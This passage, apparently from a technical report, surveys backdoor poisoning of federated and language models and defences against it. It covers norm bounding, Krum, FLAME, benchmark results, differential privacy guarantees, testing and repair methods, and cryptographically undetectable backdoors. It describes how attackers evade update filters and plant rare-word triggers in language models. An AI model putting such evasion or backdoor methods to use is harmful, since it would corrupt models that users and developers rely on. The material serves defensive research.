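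A compromise is to train the temporary model with noise as well and use it to judge each user's samples separately. This uses part of the privacy budget. One of Google's English models had a budget of 0.232, on a scale where the privacy losses from successive trainings add up, and needed a noise level of 5.16. If the temporary model took half the budget, the final one would need about √2 times as much noise, or 7.3. With the same total budget and number of rounds, the older system would have needed 9.54, so the filter would cancel about half of the noise reduction that the enclaves made possible. The noise would also make the temporary model less likely to learn a trigger from a few hundred poisoned samples, and the filter can't detect those samples unless the model learns the trigger.

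The provider can also see which encrypted uploads the program loads in each round, but not what they contain. If the program stopped loading the uploads it had rejected, the provider would learn whose data looked suspicious. The program should therefore keep loading them and ignore their contents.

Engineers could still receive noisy statistics. If the filter judges users separately and counts each affected user once, a privacy budget of 0.01 on the same scale is enough to release the total with a typical error of about seven people. Engineers could learn, for example, that about 500 people had lost photos from their landscapes albums, but they couldn't open those photos to check whether the filter had stopped an attack or removed ordinary pictures of ferry tickets.

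## Screening updates when the phone cannot be trusted

An attacker who controls a phone can skip any filter on it and write the update himself. In the older form of federated learning, the server receives only the update from him. It can limit how far one update moves the model, and it can try to identify malicious updates.

### Limiting the length of updates

An update is a list of numbers, and its length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of their squares. Norm bounding shrinks any update u that is longer than a limit M, without changing its direction:

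clipped update = u / max(1, ‖u‖ / M)

Suppose 100 phones take part with equal weights. The 99 honest updates have length 1, and the attacker's has length 100. Without a limit on length, the attacker moves the average by 100/100 = 1, while the honest phones together could move it by at most 0.99. With a limit of M = 2, the server shrinks the attacker's update to length 2, so it moves the average by only 0.02, and leaves the honest updates unchanged. A limit of 0.5 would reduce the attacker's effect to 0.005, but it would also halve every honest update, which slows training.

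Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested a limit on the length of updates, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people. Each round used 30 clients, one of them malicious. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s, and he knew the limit and kept his updates just within it. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 5 failed to stop the attack, but a limit of 3 stopped it with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary digits.

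Adding a little random noise made the limit of 5 more effective. Researchers call this combination weak differential privacy because the noise is too weak to provide meaningful privacy.

An attacker who stays below the limit can still choose the direction of his update. Late in training, honest updates point in largely unrelated directions and mostly cancel out. If 95 of 100 phones send honest, unrelated updates of length 1, those updates together move the average by only about √95 / 100, or 0.1. The other five phones can move it about as far by all sending the same malicious update of length 2.

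Language models are especially vulnerable because an attacker can plant a backdoor in them with a small update. A model stores a list of numbers for each word, and the attack in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) changed only the numbers for rare trigger words. Under a limit on update size that didn't harm ordinary accuracy, the backdoor ended up working almost as well as it did with no limit. It still worked about 75% of the time under noise strong enough to damage the main task.

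*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) also found only partial protection on text. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still worked between 60% and 70% of the time with a limit of 10. On tweets, a backdoor still worked 43% of the time with a limit of 15, and adding noise lowered this to 35%.

### Picking out suspicious updates

A server that can read individual updates can compare them, but length alone is a poor way to spot malicious ones once the attacker stops enlarging them. In an experiment with very uneven data, *Coward* (2025) found that malicious updates were slightly shorter than most honest ones.

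Krum, a method from 2017, adds up the squared distances from each update to the nearest other updates and keeps the update with the lowest total. With n updates, it counts the n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the maximum number of attackers, which the server has to assume.

For example, if five phones send the numbers 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, and f = 1, each number's total covers its two nearest neighbours. The totals are 5, 2, 5, 13 and 52. Krum keeps the update 2, which has the lowest total, and discards the other four, although at most one of them came from an attacker. Multi-Krum, a milder version, averages several updates with the lowest totals.

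FoolsGold works on the opposite principle. One attacker with many phones tends to send similar updates, so FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose updates are unusually alike. It measures this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

FoolsGold looks for attackers whose updates resemble each other, so a lone attacker can avoid it. Zhao, Hu and colleagues point out in *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (2019) that several attackers can also avoid it by splitting the backdoor into updates with unrelated directions.

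FLAME groups updates by direction and keeps the largest group. It then clips those updates and adds noise to weaken any backdoor that got through. DeepSight infers what kind of data a client trained on from how its update changes the model, especially the layer that produces the labels. It groups similar clients and rejects groups that seem to have trained on a suspiciously narrow set of labels.

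AlignIns, which Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, proposed, makes two checks on each update:

1. Calculate the cosine similarity between the update and the current model's parameters.
2. For every parameter, find out whether most clients want to raise or lower it. Then take the k parameters that this update changes most, and calculate the share of them that it moves in the majority's direction.

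Each check gives one number x per client, and the server converts it to a score:

λ = (x − median) / standard deviation

It rejects a client if either score is too far from zero, and clips the remaining updates to their median length. Suppose five clients agree with the majority on 70%, 72%, 71%, 69% and 40% of their largest changes. The fifth client scores −2.5, while the others score within 0.2 of zero. If the fourth client also had 40%, the standard deviation would grow and both would score only −2.0, so several attackers are harder to detect than one.

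In BackdoorIndicator (2024), the server trains the model on a small extra task before a round, using samples unlike anything the clients hold. Ordinary training on a phone tends to erase the model's ability to do this task, but training on a backdoor tends to preserve it, because the poisoned samples are also unlike ordinary data. The server therefore flags clients as suspicious if their models still perform the task well.

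| Method | What counts as suspicious | Assumption about the number of honest clients | Assumption about honest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Large distance from other updates | More than half are honest, and the server knows a maximum for the rest | Similar enough for updates to lie close together |
| FoolsGold | Close similarity to another update | No majority needed, but the attackers must act alike | Different enough for updates to diverge |
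| FLAME | Direction outside the largest group | More than half | Similar enough to form one group |
| DeepSight | Signs of narrow training data | More than half | Varied labels on each client |
| AlignIns | Unusual direction or signs | More than half | Broad agreement on the main changes |
| BackdoorIndicator | Planted task survives training | No majority needed | Ordinary training erases the planted task |

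On phones, the assumptions about data fail more often than the assumption that most participants are honest. An attacker would struggle to control half the phones in a round of thousands, but two honest owners can easily have unrelated photos or use different languages. The attacker can also make his updates look average, which an honest user with unusual photos has no reason to do.

### Results when attackers are chosen at random

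Many published tests let the attackers take part in every round or all at once. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead selected clients at random in *BackFed*, as a real server does. Their attack started from a fully trained model and ran for 300 rounds, with 10% of clients malicious. That share is still at least 100 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

The strongest attacks adjusted the trigger to the current model. On CIFAR-10 with no defence, IBA, which trains a small network to produce triggers, worked 100% of the time, and A3FL, which optimises a patch, worked 97% of the time. An ordinary patch worked 58% of the time, rare pictures with wrong labels 47%, and a trigger split among the attackers 38%. On handwritten characters (FEMNIST), the rare pictures were the second most successful attack, at 92%, and the split trigger almost never worked.

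IBA's trigger fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before the attackers had sent any updates, because it exploits features that the clean model uses. Screening updates therefore cannot prevent this part of the attack's success.

The next table gives attack success rates for several defences. In the column for a single round, all the attackers took part at once and enlarged their updates. RLR, a method from 2021, reverses the change to any parameter on which too few clients agree. The last column gives accuracy when nobody attacks:

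| Defence | Patch, CIFAR-10 | Patch, FEMNIST | IBA, CIFAR-10 | Single round, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 65.2% | 100% | 99.4% | 74.8% |
| Norm bounding | 48.9% | 66.9% | 100% | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| Median of each parameter | 59.5% | 26.4% | 100% | 49.8% | 54.1% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 0.2% | 100% | 75.8% | 68.2% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 10.2% |
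| RLR | 11.3% | 0.2% | 60.8% | 0.0% | 27.9% |

Norm bounding completely stopped the enlarged updates but did little against attackers who sent updates of normal size over many rounds. On CIFAR-10, Krum stopped the normal-sized updates but did little against the enlarged ones, because these lay closer to one another than to the honest updates and Krum chose among them. Krum also failed against rare pictures on FEMNIST, where the attack worked 96.5% of the time, more often than with no defence. RLR resisted more attacks than any other method in the table, but its clean accuracy of 28% would make it useless in a product.

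The methods that try to identify attackers did worse than their inventors' results suggest. Against the patch on CIFAR-10, FLAME rejected 11.5% of the malicious updates, and only 4.1% of the updates it rejected were malicious. Rejecting clients at random would have been more precise, because about 15% of the updates would be malicious on average in rounds with at least one attacker. DeepSight rejected 10% of the malicious updates in that test but 94% in the same test on FEMNIST.

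Multi-Krum performed best on CIFAR-10, catching 83% of malicious updates. However, Dao and colleagues gave it the number of attackers in each round, which a real server would not have. Even so, IBA worked 100% of the time.

### Honest users who look like attackers

Rejecting an update discards all of the phone's training from that round. If a stranger planted 25 of the 500 pictures on an honest owner's phone, a good filter on the phone removes those 25, but a server that rejects the update also loses the other 475. The server can also mistakenly reject an update from a phone with no planted pictures, and then it loses all 500.

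*FedSurrogate*, a paper from 2026 that proposes a defence of the same name, measured how often this happens on four image datasets. It used 20 clients with uneven data, four of them malicious, and all of them took part in every round. Dao and colleagues measured the same rate in rounds without any attackers:

| Method | Honest clients rejected, *FedSurrogate* | Honest clients rejected, Dao and colleagues |
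|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 31% to 32% | 39.3% |
| FoolsGold | 1% to 42% | not reported |
| AlignIns | 6% to 58% | not tested |
| DeepSight | not tested | 25.6% |
| BackdoorIndicator | not tested | 99.1% |
| FedSurrogate | 1% to 9% | not tested |

BackdoorIndicator's high detection rates in *BackFed*, over 99% for some attacks, therefore mean little, since it rejected almost everyone.

FLAME caught at least 99.8% of attackers in *FedSurrogate*, but only 7% to 36% on CIFAR-10 in *BackFed*. In *FedSurrogate*, attackers trained for five passes over their data and honest clients for two, which probably made the malicious updates easier to recognise. FLAME stopped the backdoors in that study, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from about 70% to 57%.

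At these rates, a large system could exclude many more honest phones for each attacker. If 0.1% of the phones in a round of 6,500 are malicious, there are six or seven attackers. A method that wrongly rejects 32% of honest phones would exclude about 2,080 of them, or 320 for each attacker. At 1.1%, the lowest rate in the table's *FedSurrogate* row, it would still exclude about 11 honest phones per attacker.

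The losses also fall on some people more than others. *Coward* found that honest clients with large updates looked more suspicious, and that some of them had a lot of very uneven data. Someone who types in a minority dialect might produce such updates every time. The server would then reject that person's updates round after round, and the keyboard would never learn the dialect, even if average accuracy barely changed.

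FedSurrogate reduces the loss by giving suspected clients less weight instead of rejecting them outright. It first finds the few layers in which the clients' updates disagree most, and groups the clients using only those layers. It then scores each client over many rounds and readmits some suspects at 70% of the normal weight. For the other suspects, it replaces only the suspicious layers with those of the most similar trusted client and counts the result at 30%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 2.4 points lower than with a plain average under attack, and backdoors worked at most 2.1% of the time on any dataset.

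This approach suits a small group of permanent participants better than a population of phones. The server has to recognise each client and remember its scores, but a phone in Google's older system might join only eight rounds out of thousands. Two or three scores are weak evidence of whether a phone is malicious or merely unusual.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, address attackers who vary how well they hide. Their defence first scales all updates to a common range and measures how much the directions vary, which gives a spread D. It then raises the size of every number in an update to the power

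φ = 1 + (φₘₐₓ − 1) × e^(−κD)

where φₘₐₓ and κ are fixed settings. When the updates look much alike, D is small and φ is high, which exaggerates small differences. With φ = 2, for instance, the numbers 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09, so one is now nine times the other instead of three times. Finally, the server averages the clients that agree most with the rest, and keeps a fixed number of clients closest to that average.

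With 200 clients, 20 of them in each round, FAROS reduced the success rates of three attacks on CIFAR-10 to between 0.5% and 3.4%, according to the paper's main table. For one attack, the rate is 2.7% in the table but 4.7% in the paper's text. Accuracy was at most 2.3 points lower than with plain averaging.

FAROS needs an honest majority in every round. Because it always keeps the same number of clients, it rejects honest ones even when nobody attacks. An attacker with several phones might exploit the adjustment by sending a few scattered updates, which would raise D and make the server less sensitive to the attacker's other updates. None of the three tested attacks used this method.

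### Letting other phones vote

The server has no photos to test a model on, but the phones do. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), the server combines the updates as usual and sends the new model to a random set of phones. Each phone measures the model's error rate for every label on its own data and compares it with the error rates of recent models. If the errors have changed more than expected, the phone votes against the new model. If enough phones vote against it, the server discards the whole round and keeps the old model.

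BaFFLe works with secure aggregation because the clients judge only the combined model. It also doesn't need phones that hold the attacker's trigger, because planting a backdoor tends to change the model's errors on one or a few ordinary labels. Andreina and colleagues report that it detected up to 100% of attacks, with false alarms in fewer than 5% of cases, when none of the voting clients held backdoor samples. They tested it against the original model-replacement attack, which changes the model abruptly. A backdoor that grows over hundreds of rounds should change each new model much less.

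Discarding whole rounds also becomes impractical in large systems. If 0.1% of phones are malicious, almost every round of 6,500 phones includes at least one, so a vote that rejected every affected round would stop nearly all training. BaFFLe is therefore more useful for detecting sudden changes than for protecting against a few persistent attackers.

Zhao and colleagues reduce the penalty by having clients vote on groups of updates. The server might divide 100 updates into 20 groups of five, average each group and send each average to several clients. The clients report only whether the averaged update classifies each kind of sample correctly, so a malicious client can't distort the result with an extreme score. The server then gives suspicious groups less weight, which also reduces the influence of any honest clients in them.

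The method doesn't cover pixel triggers such as the yellow square. Zhao and colleagues leave them out because, they argue, an attacker can't alter the pictures an honest person gives the model. That doesn't hold for a photo app, since anyone can send its user a picture with a yellow square.

*FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) has clients review each update separately. Each reviewer calculates the loss for every update on the reviewer's own data, ranks the updates and counts those with an unusually high loss. The server takes the median of these counts as the number of attackers and removes that many updates by majority vote. This can catch attacks that lower accuracy, but a careful backdoor leaves the loss on clean data almost unchanged. Reviewing is also demanding for phones, since 20 updates to a model with 10 million four-byte parameters come to 800 MB. It also lets reviewers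 see other people's updates.

A more direct test is to look for the trigger itself. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) does this in a network without a central server, where participants exchange models with their neighbours. Each participant checks every model it receives for a small pattern that makes the model give one particular label. Uneven data cause many false alarms. For example, a neighbour whose images are mostly landscapes sends a model that already leans towards "landscape". The participant therefore asks the sender's other neighbours what they found. They recover similar patterns if the backdoor is real, and unrelated, random-looking ones if it isn't.

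This lowered attack success from over 70% to below 7% and kept accuracy within 5 points of a defence that knew who the attackers were. The main design targets small patches. It also requires every participant to have several honest neighbours who can read the same model. Such access might suit a group of hospitals, but on phones it would expose people's updates to strangers.

### Screening updates that nobody may read

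Except for BaFFLe, all these methods require the server to see more than secure aggregation allows. Even norm bounding is a problem, because the server can't shrink an update without reading it. Honest phones can clip their own updates before encrypting them, but a malicious phone will skip that step.

A zero-knowledge proof can enforce the limit by letting a phone prove that the update it adds to the sum is no longer than M, without revealing the update. The phone also has to prove that each number in the update lies within an allowed range, because the arithmetic in these protocols wraps around like a clock, and a huge number could otherwise pass as a small one. A keyboard model can have up to 10 million parameters, so the proof covers millions of numbers in every round. In 2019, Sun and colleagues named such range proofs as a possible solution but said that making them efficient was still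 a research problem.

A range proof shows only that the update's norm is within the limit. An attacker can give a valid proof for a poisoned update that stays within it, so range proofs provide only norm bounding.

Secure multi-party computation can support more complicated checks. Each phone splits its update into random-looking shares and sends them to two or more servers, which calculate distances or similarities together. No server can read an update unless the servers collude. The amount of computation depends heavily on the check. For 6,500 phones and 10 million parameters, measuring every update's length takes 65 billion multiplications, while Krum takes about 210 trillion because it compares 21 million pairs of updates. Calculating on shares is also slower than calculating on ordinary numbers.

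These checks take little time when the server can read the updates. Dao and colleagues measured 0.35 seconds for a plain average of 30 small models and 0.44 seconds for Krum. Hu and colleagues give two figures for the running time FAROS added, 3% in their table and 14% in their text. A server enclave could decrypt and screen updates at roughly this speed and release only the combined result, as long as its hardware is secure.

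In Google's new enclave system, the approved program calculates the updates itself, so it can clip them reliably. Krum and FLAME compare users with one another, so, like a sample filter that does the same, they could break the differential privacy guarantee.

### What a guarantee covers, and what it costs

Screening methods work until someone finds an attack that evades them. Differential privacy gives a guarantee against poisoning that holds whatever malicious phones send, as long as the server enforces the clipping limit. If phones clip their own updates under secure aggregation, a malicious phone can exceed the limit, and the guarantee no longer applies.

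The guarantee can be turned into a statement about one photo. Suppose training without the attacker would produce a model that labels a receipt with a yellow square "document" with probability p₁, and gives the most likely other label with probability p₂. These probabilities refer to the random noise in training. Ignoring δ, k malicious phones can divide p₁ by at most e^(kε) and multiply p₂ by at most e^(kε). "Document" therefore remains the most likely label if

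p₁ > e^(2kε) × p₂

The strongest of the Gboard guarantees that Daly and colleagues listed in 2024 has ε = 0.994. If p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.05, then with one malicious phone p₁ is still at least 0.33 and p₂ at most 0.14, so the label cannot change. With two, p₁ could fall to 0.12 and p₂ could rise to 0.37, so the label is no longer guaranteed. The label guarantee also applies to the average over many possible training runs, not to the single model the company ships.

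The noise and clipping also reduce accuracy. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested both on word prediction with 1,000 participants per round. The backdoor still worked when the attacker controlled 50 participants in a single round. Settings strict enough to stop it greatly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary text.

Phones can also add the noise themselves, which is called local differential privacy. In one experiment in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, this lowered the backdoor's success rate to 10%, compared with 14% for weak noise, but accuracy on the main task fell to 67%. On the Reddit comments, three backdoors still worked between 43% and 55% of the time.

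CRFL, which Xie, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021, aims to certify individual predictions. According to Dao and colleagues, the server clips the shared model's parameters after each round and adds noise to them. To classify a photo, the finished system makes many noisy copies of the model and uses the label that most of them predict. If the majority is large enough, a calculation shows that a limited attack during training couldn't have changed the label.

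The certificate assumes limits on the number of attackers, the share of their samples they poison and the size of the changes they make. A defender who underestimates any of these gets a certificate for a weaker attack than the real one. More noise allows a certificate against stronger attacks, but it makes the copies less accurate and their votes closer, so the system can certify fewer photos. Each prediction also requires running many copies of the model, which uses more time and battery on a phone.

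## Testing a defence, and repairing a model that was poisoned anyway

A certificate covers only the attack its calculation assumes, so developers also have to attack the system themselves. They can't plant backdoors in a model that people use, so they need a separate copy of the system. The copy can be a set of simulated phones with realistic data, or an enclave program that adds poisoned samples to real uploads, releases only noisy counts and deletes the model afterwards.

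### A test in five steps

1. **Plant known triggers.** Start with the numbers in the threat description, such as 500 honest phones with five pictures each, then try a tenth and ten times as many. Include a patch with wrong labels, a warped trigger, a source-specific trigger with cover samples and a clean-label attack such as Narcissus. Do one run without poison.
2. **Run the filter and count.** Record the detection rate for each attack. Record the false positive rate for each album and each group of users, including people with unusual photos.
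3. **Train to the end and measure attack success.** Try the trigger at full strength and on each class separately. Train one model on the unfiltered data, to check that the attack works at all, and one on clean data, to see how often the trigger fools a model without a backdoor.
4. **Keep training.** In one copy, run clean rounds to see whether the backdoor fades. In another, keep adding the poison that gets past the filter for as long as the real model would train.
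5. **Repeat the test against an attacker who knows the filter.**

For the last step, the tester can generate thousands of candidate photos, run the filter on them and plant only those that pass. He can also weaken the trigger in the training data, as Qi and colleagues did in their adaptive attack. To compare attacks fairly, he must give each the same number of attackers and updates. Lian and colleagues found tests of split triggers that had not done this.

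Evasion attacks alter an input to fool a finished model. Researchers often tested defences to them against weak attackers, and stronger attacks later broke those defences, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025). One team got past 13 published defences by designing attacks specifically for them. The same could easily happen to filters for poisoned data, which is the reason for this step.

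### How many samples the test needs

If a filter misses each poisoned photo with probability q, it catches all n planted photos with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the q that makes this probability 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 60, this gives 4.9%. A filter that catches all 60 planted photos might therefore still miss almost one in 20. The same formula applies to false alarms on clean photos:

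| What the test should show | Samples needed with no errors | Samples needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 5% | about 60 | about 95 |
| Miss rate below 0.5% | about 600 | about 950 |
| False positive rate below 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,750 |
| False positive rate below 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,500 |

In the earlier example with a million phones, the filter had to catch more than 99.5% of the poison. Checking this takes about 600 planted photos. Planting them all in one training set could make the trigger easier to detect than in the attack the developer expects, so ten runs with 60 photos each would be a fairer test.

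The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but errors on photos from the same person are not. If 30,000 clean photos come from only 60 people, the tester learns little about unusual users. To show that fewer than 1% of the people in a group lose, say, a tenth of their photos, the tester must check about 300 people from that group and find no such loss.

Results also vary between training runs. In their review of backdoor defences, Abad and colleagues repeated one patch attack ten times for each of several defences. Clean accuracy was stable with most of them, but the attack success rate varied widely with more than half. If the backdoor fails in all ten runs, the formula above gives an upper bound of about 26% on the share of runs in which it would work. Lowering that bound below 5% takes about 60 runs without a success, which is feasible for a small photo classifier but takes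 a lot of compute for a large model.

### What published tests leave out

Abad and colleagues reviewed defence papers from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025, and few come close to this procedure. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and about 20% on ImageNet-1K. Most tests used visible triggers with changed labels, and the newest of the five most common attacks dates from 2021. About 5% of the papers reported how long the defence takes to run.

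About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. The other 42% or so are a large gap, although the review's introduction exaggerates it by claiming that such tests almost never happen. Fewer than 5% of the defences work before training, when a filter would do the most good. Nearly 60% are meant to detect or repair a backdoor after training.

The review's own experiments tested 15 defences (16 according to its abstract) against five attacks, using four types of network and three datasets, and took more than 170 days of computing. Defences that worked on handwritten digits often failed on larger datasets. On ImageNet-1K, every defence except Meta-Sift either left the backdoor working or ruined the model's accuracy, and several didn't finish within ten hours. A defence could also fail against an easy attack. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary patch attack still worked 93.8%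 of the time against a clustering defence.

The researchers kept every defence at its default settings and acknowledge that this probably made some look worse than they are. They tested the defences only on images, and their lowest poisoning rate was 0.5%, 50 times the rate in the million-phone example. A developer can therefore use the review to rule out weak methods, but not to choose a threshold for phone data.

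### Stopping and going back

If a test or a complaint reveals a backdoor, the developer should stop training at once, save a copy of the poisoned model for analysis and send phones an earlier version. A developer who knows the trigger can measure its success rate on every saved version and find when that rate began to rise.

The developer should go back further than that point, because a backdoor can be almost complete before it has any visible effect. In the earlier simple model of fading, with no filter and 1% fading per round, the backdoor starts to work at round 69, but it already has 91% of the strength it needs at round 60. If he restores the version from round 60 and the poison keeps arriving, the backdoor will work again nine rounds later, so he has to remove the source of the poison before he resumes training.

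### Reconstructing the trigger

Often nobody knows the trigger. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, searches for it in the finished model. For each label t, it looks for a mask m, which selects pixels, and a pattern p to put there. Together they should make the model label clean photos as t while covering as little of each photo as possible. The method minimises

loss(model((1 − m) × photo + m × p), t) + λ × size of m

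where λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. Making a clean model call a receipt a landscape usually means covering much of the receipt. In a backdoored model, a small square is enough.

Suppose the smallest masks cover 1,900, 2,100 and 2,300 pixels for three albums and 240 for landscapes. The median is 2,000, and the median distance from it is 200, so landscapes score 1,760 / (1.4826 × 200) = 5.9. Neural Cleanse treats a label with an unusually small mask as suspicious if it scores above 2. The developer can then add the recovered pattern to clean photos and retrain the model on them with their correct labels, so that it learns to ignore the pattern. The developer can also search the training data for the pattern.

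Like shadow learning, the method doesn't suit a keyboard model, because it assumes a small trigger and needs a separate search for every label. In Abad and colleagues' tests, Neural Cleanse and two other detectors found successful patch attacks in several types of network but missed successful Narcissus attacks. The repair can also fail to remove a trigger that the search has found, as happened in Lian and colleagues' tests with the trigger split across four corners.

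### Pruning, fine-tuning and unlearning

Other repairs don't require knowing the trigger. Pruning deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean photos, because some of them may respond only to the trigger. It fails if the backdoor relies on neurons that clean photos also activate.

Fine-tuning on trusted data, like clean rounds of training, relies on the model forgetting the backdoor, so a durable backdoor may survive it. Two methods do more than fine-tune the model. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to imitate the copy's internal responses. I-BAU searches for small changes to photos that cause many errors and trains the model to resist them.

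Abad and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-100. The table gives averages over attacks and networks:

| Poisoning rate | Attack success after NAD | Clean accuracy after NAD | Attack success after I-BAU | Clean accuracy after I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0.6% | 68.3% | 0.6% | 39.6% |
| 0.5% | 32.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 33.2% | 64.5% | 24.6% | 40.2% |
| 5% | 20.5% | 61.8% | 25.9% | 38.6% |
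| 20% | 25.0% | 62.1% | 26.2% | 38.2% |

NAD reduced the success rate of the simpler triggers to 1% or less, so its average attack success rates come mostly from harder attacks. It appears to do better at 5% poisoning than at 1%, probably only because the results at higher rates exclude Narcissus. Narcissus poisons only its target class, which makes up 1% of CIFAR-100, so it can't reach the higher rates. On ImageNet-1K, both methods severely reduced clean accuracy.

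A developer who has identified poisoned samples can train the model to unlearn them by raising its loss on them. Anti-Backdoor Learning does this with the samples it sets aside. In the same experiments, the model's accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images was 79.9% when none of the training data was poisoned, 70.0% when 0.5% was and 17.9% when 20% was. Unlearning can therefore reduce accuracy on ordinary photos far more than the backdoor itself would have.

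### Removing malicious clients after the fact

A server that has identified malicious clients can try to remove their influence without starting again. Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, proposed a method called Crab, which works from stored updates:

1. During training, the server keeps the 60% of rounds in which the model changed most. For each of these, it keeps the updates of the 70% of clients whose direction was closest to the average.
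2. After identifying the malicious clients, it estimates their influence on each stored model and returns to the latest one where this influence is below a limit.
3. The honest clients train again from there. The server gives each new update the length of the same client's stored update, so one of length 0.5 is multiplied by 1.6 if the stored one had length 0.8.

The researchers simulated 20 clients over 40 rounds. With half of them malicious, the handwritten-digit model's accuracy fell to 46.7%. Crab restored it to 88.1%, compared with 93.3% for full retraining. The backdoor's success rate fell to around 10%, about the share of test pictures that belonged to the target class. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 46.6% after recovery.

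Crab usually went back to a model from between the second and seventh rounds. When the researchers set a much looser limit on the attackers' influence, it returned to a later model that already contained the backdoor, and accuracy became unstable and fell.

Jiang and colleagues call the recovery certified because they prove a limit on the distance between the recovered model's parameters and those of a retrained one, assuming a smooth loss and bounded gradients. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the retrained model in the proof also starts from the restored version, which may already contain some poison. The limit also grows with the number of rounds and doesn't show whether the trigger still works.

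Storage is the larger obstacle for models trained on phones. Keeping updates from 70% of clients in 60% of rounds means storing 42% of all updates. An update to a keyboard model with 10 million four-byte parameters takes up 40 MB. With 6,500 phones a round and 2,000 rounds, the full history would be 520 terabytes, and Crab would keep about 218. The server would also have to read and store individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. The same phones would then have to return for more training.

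The safest repair is therefore to retrain from a trusted starting point on filtered data, which is practical for models as small as Google's keyboard models. If an enclave's decryption keys have expired, the new run needs new uploads, and phones that still hold the planted samples will upload them again.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Retraining also protects against backdoors that an inspection can't find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could add a backdoor that makes the model approve any application after a tiny change, such as different final digits in the requested amount. The paper proves that the bank may have no practical way to detect the backdoor.

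Their first construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, a hidden check changes the answer. Someone who can only query the backdoored model can't distinguish it from the original. Even someone who reads its parameters can't find an input that triggers the backdoor unless they can forge signatures.

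The second construction hides the backdoor from an inspector who has the parameters and all the training data. It applies to a simple network that computes many features of the form

cos(2π(g · x + b))

where x is the input and g and b are random numbers. The malicious trainer draws each g from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden regularity along a secret direction. Adding the secret to an input flips the sign of every feature, and so flips the answer. Detecting the regularity would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are too hard for any efficient algorithm. The trainer uses the agreed data and the agreed procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers.

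This second proof covers networks with one hidden layer. The researchers call it a proof of concept and don't show that the backdoor would survive the long training of a modern network. They also show that fine-tuning can fail completely, because anyone can rebuild a network so that its outputs stay the same but its gradients are always zero. A developer would probably notice that training no longer changed the model.

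A company that starts from a model made elsewhere faces this risk. It can train its own model instead, or demand proof of how the supplier trained the model and chose the random numbers. It can also average the model's answers over noisy copies of each input, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that this works only when the noise is larger than the change the trigger makes.

### Why planted samples give an attacker less power

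Someone who sends pictures to phones can't choose the model's parameters or its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues say that data poisoning would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because filters such as spectral signatures can find its traces. They don't prove this, and several attacks have evaded those filters.

Kaneko (2026) proves a more specific limit in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Every backdoor contains a rule that determines which inputs trigger it. If the attacker installs this rule only through the labels of poisoned samples, the model has to learn it from those samples, so a rule that is too hard to learn can't be installed this way. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

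To test this, Kaneko used lists of 16 numbers and four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One secret rule checked whether the number at a single hidden position was large. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models applied this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other rule depended on a secretly weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The models memorised many of the training examples, but neither the attackers' nor the defender's models did better than chance on new lists.

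Labelled triggers are hard to collect, and a defender rarely has thousands of them. In another experiment, the backdoor activated only when several phrases appeared together, and the defender obtained examples by searching the poisoned model for likely triggers. This worked for up to eight phrases, but it usually took more samples than the attacker had needed. With ten phrases, most attempts failed even with 10,000 samples.

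The proof also doesn't cover poisoned pictures optimised by the attacker against a secret rule, and it concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. A malicious client also has more power than someone who only plants samples. If the server doesn't limit the length of updates, the client can use model replacement to choose almost the whole model, which puts him in a position close to that of the malicious trainer in the bank example.

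### What standards and the law require

NIST's 2025 taxonomy includes poisoning among the main attacks. Companies can use the document, which NIST describes as voluntary guidance, for shared terms and advice on testing.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data. It also covers attacks on pre-trained components, and uses the term "model poisoning" for these rather than for manipulated updates.

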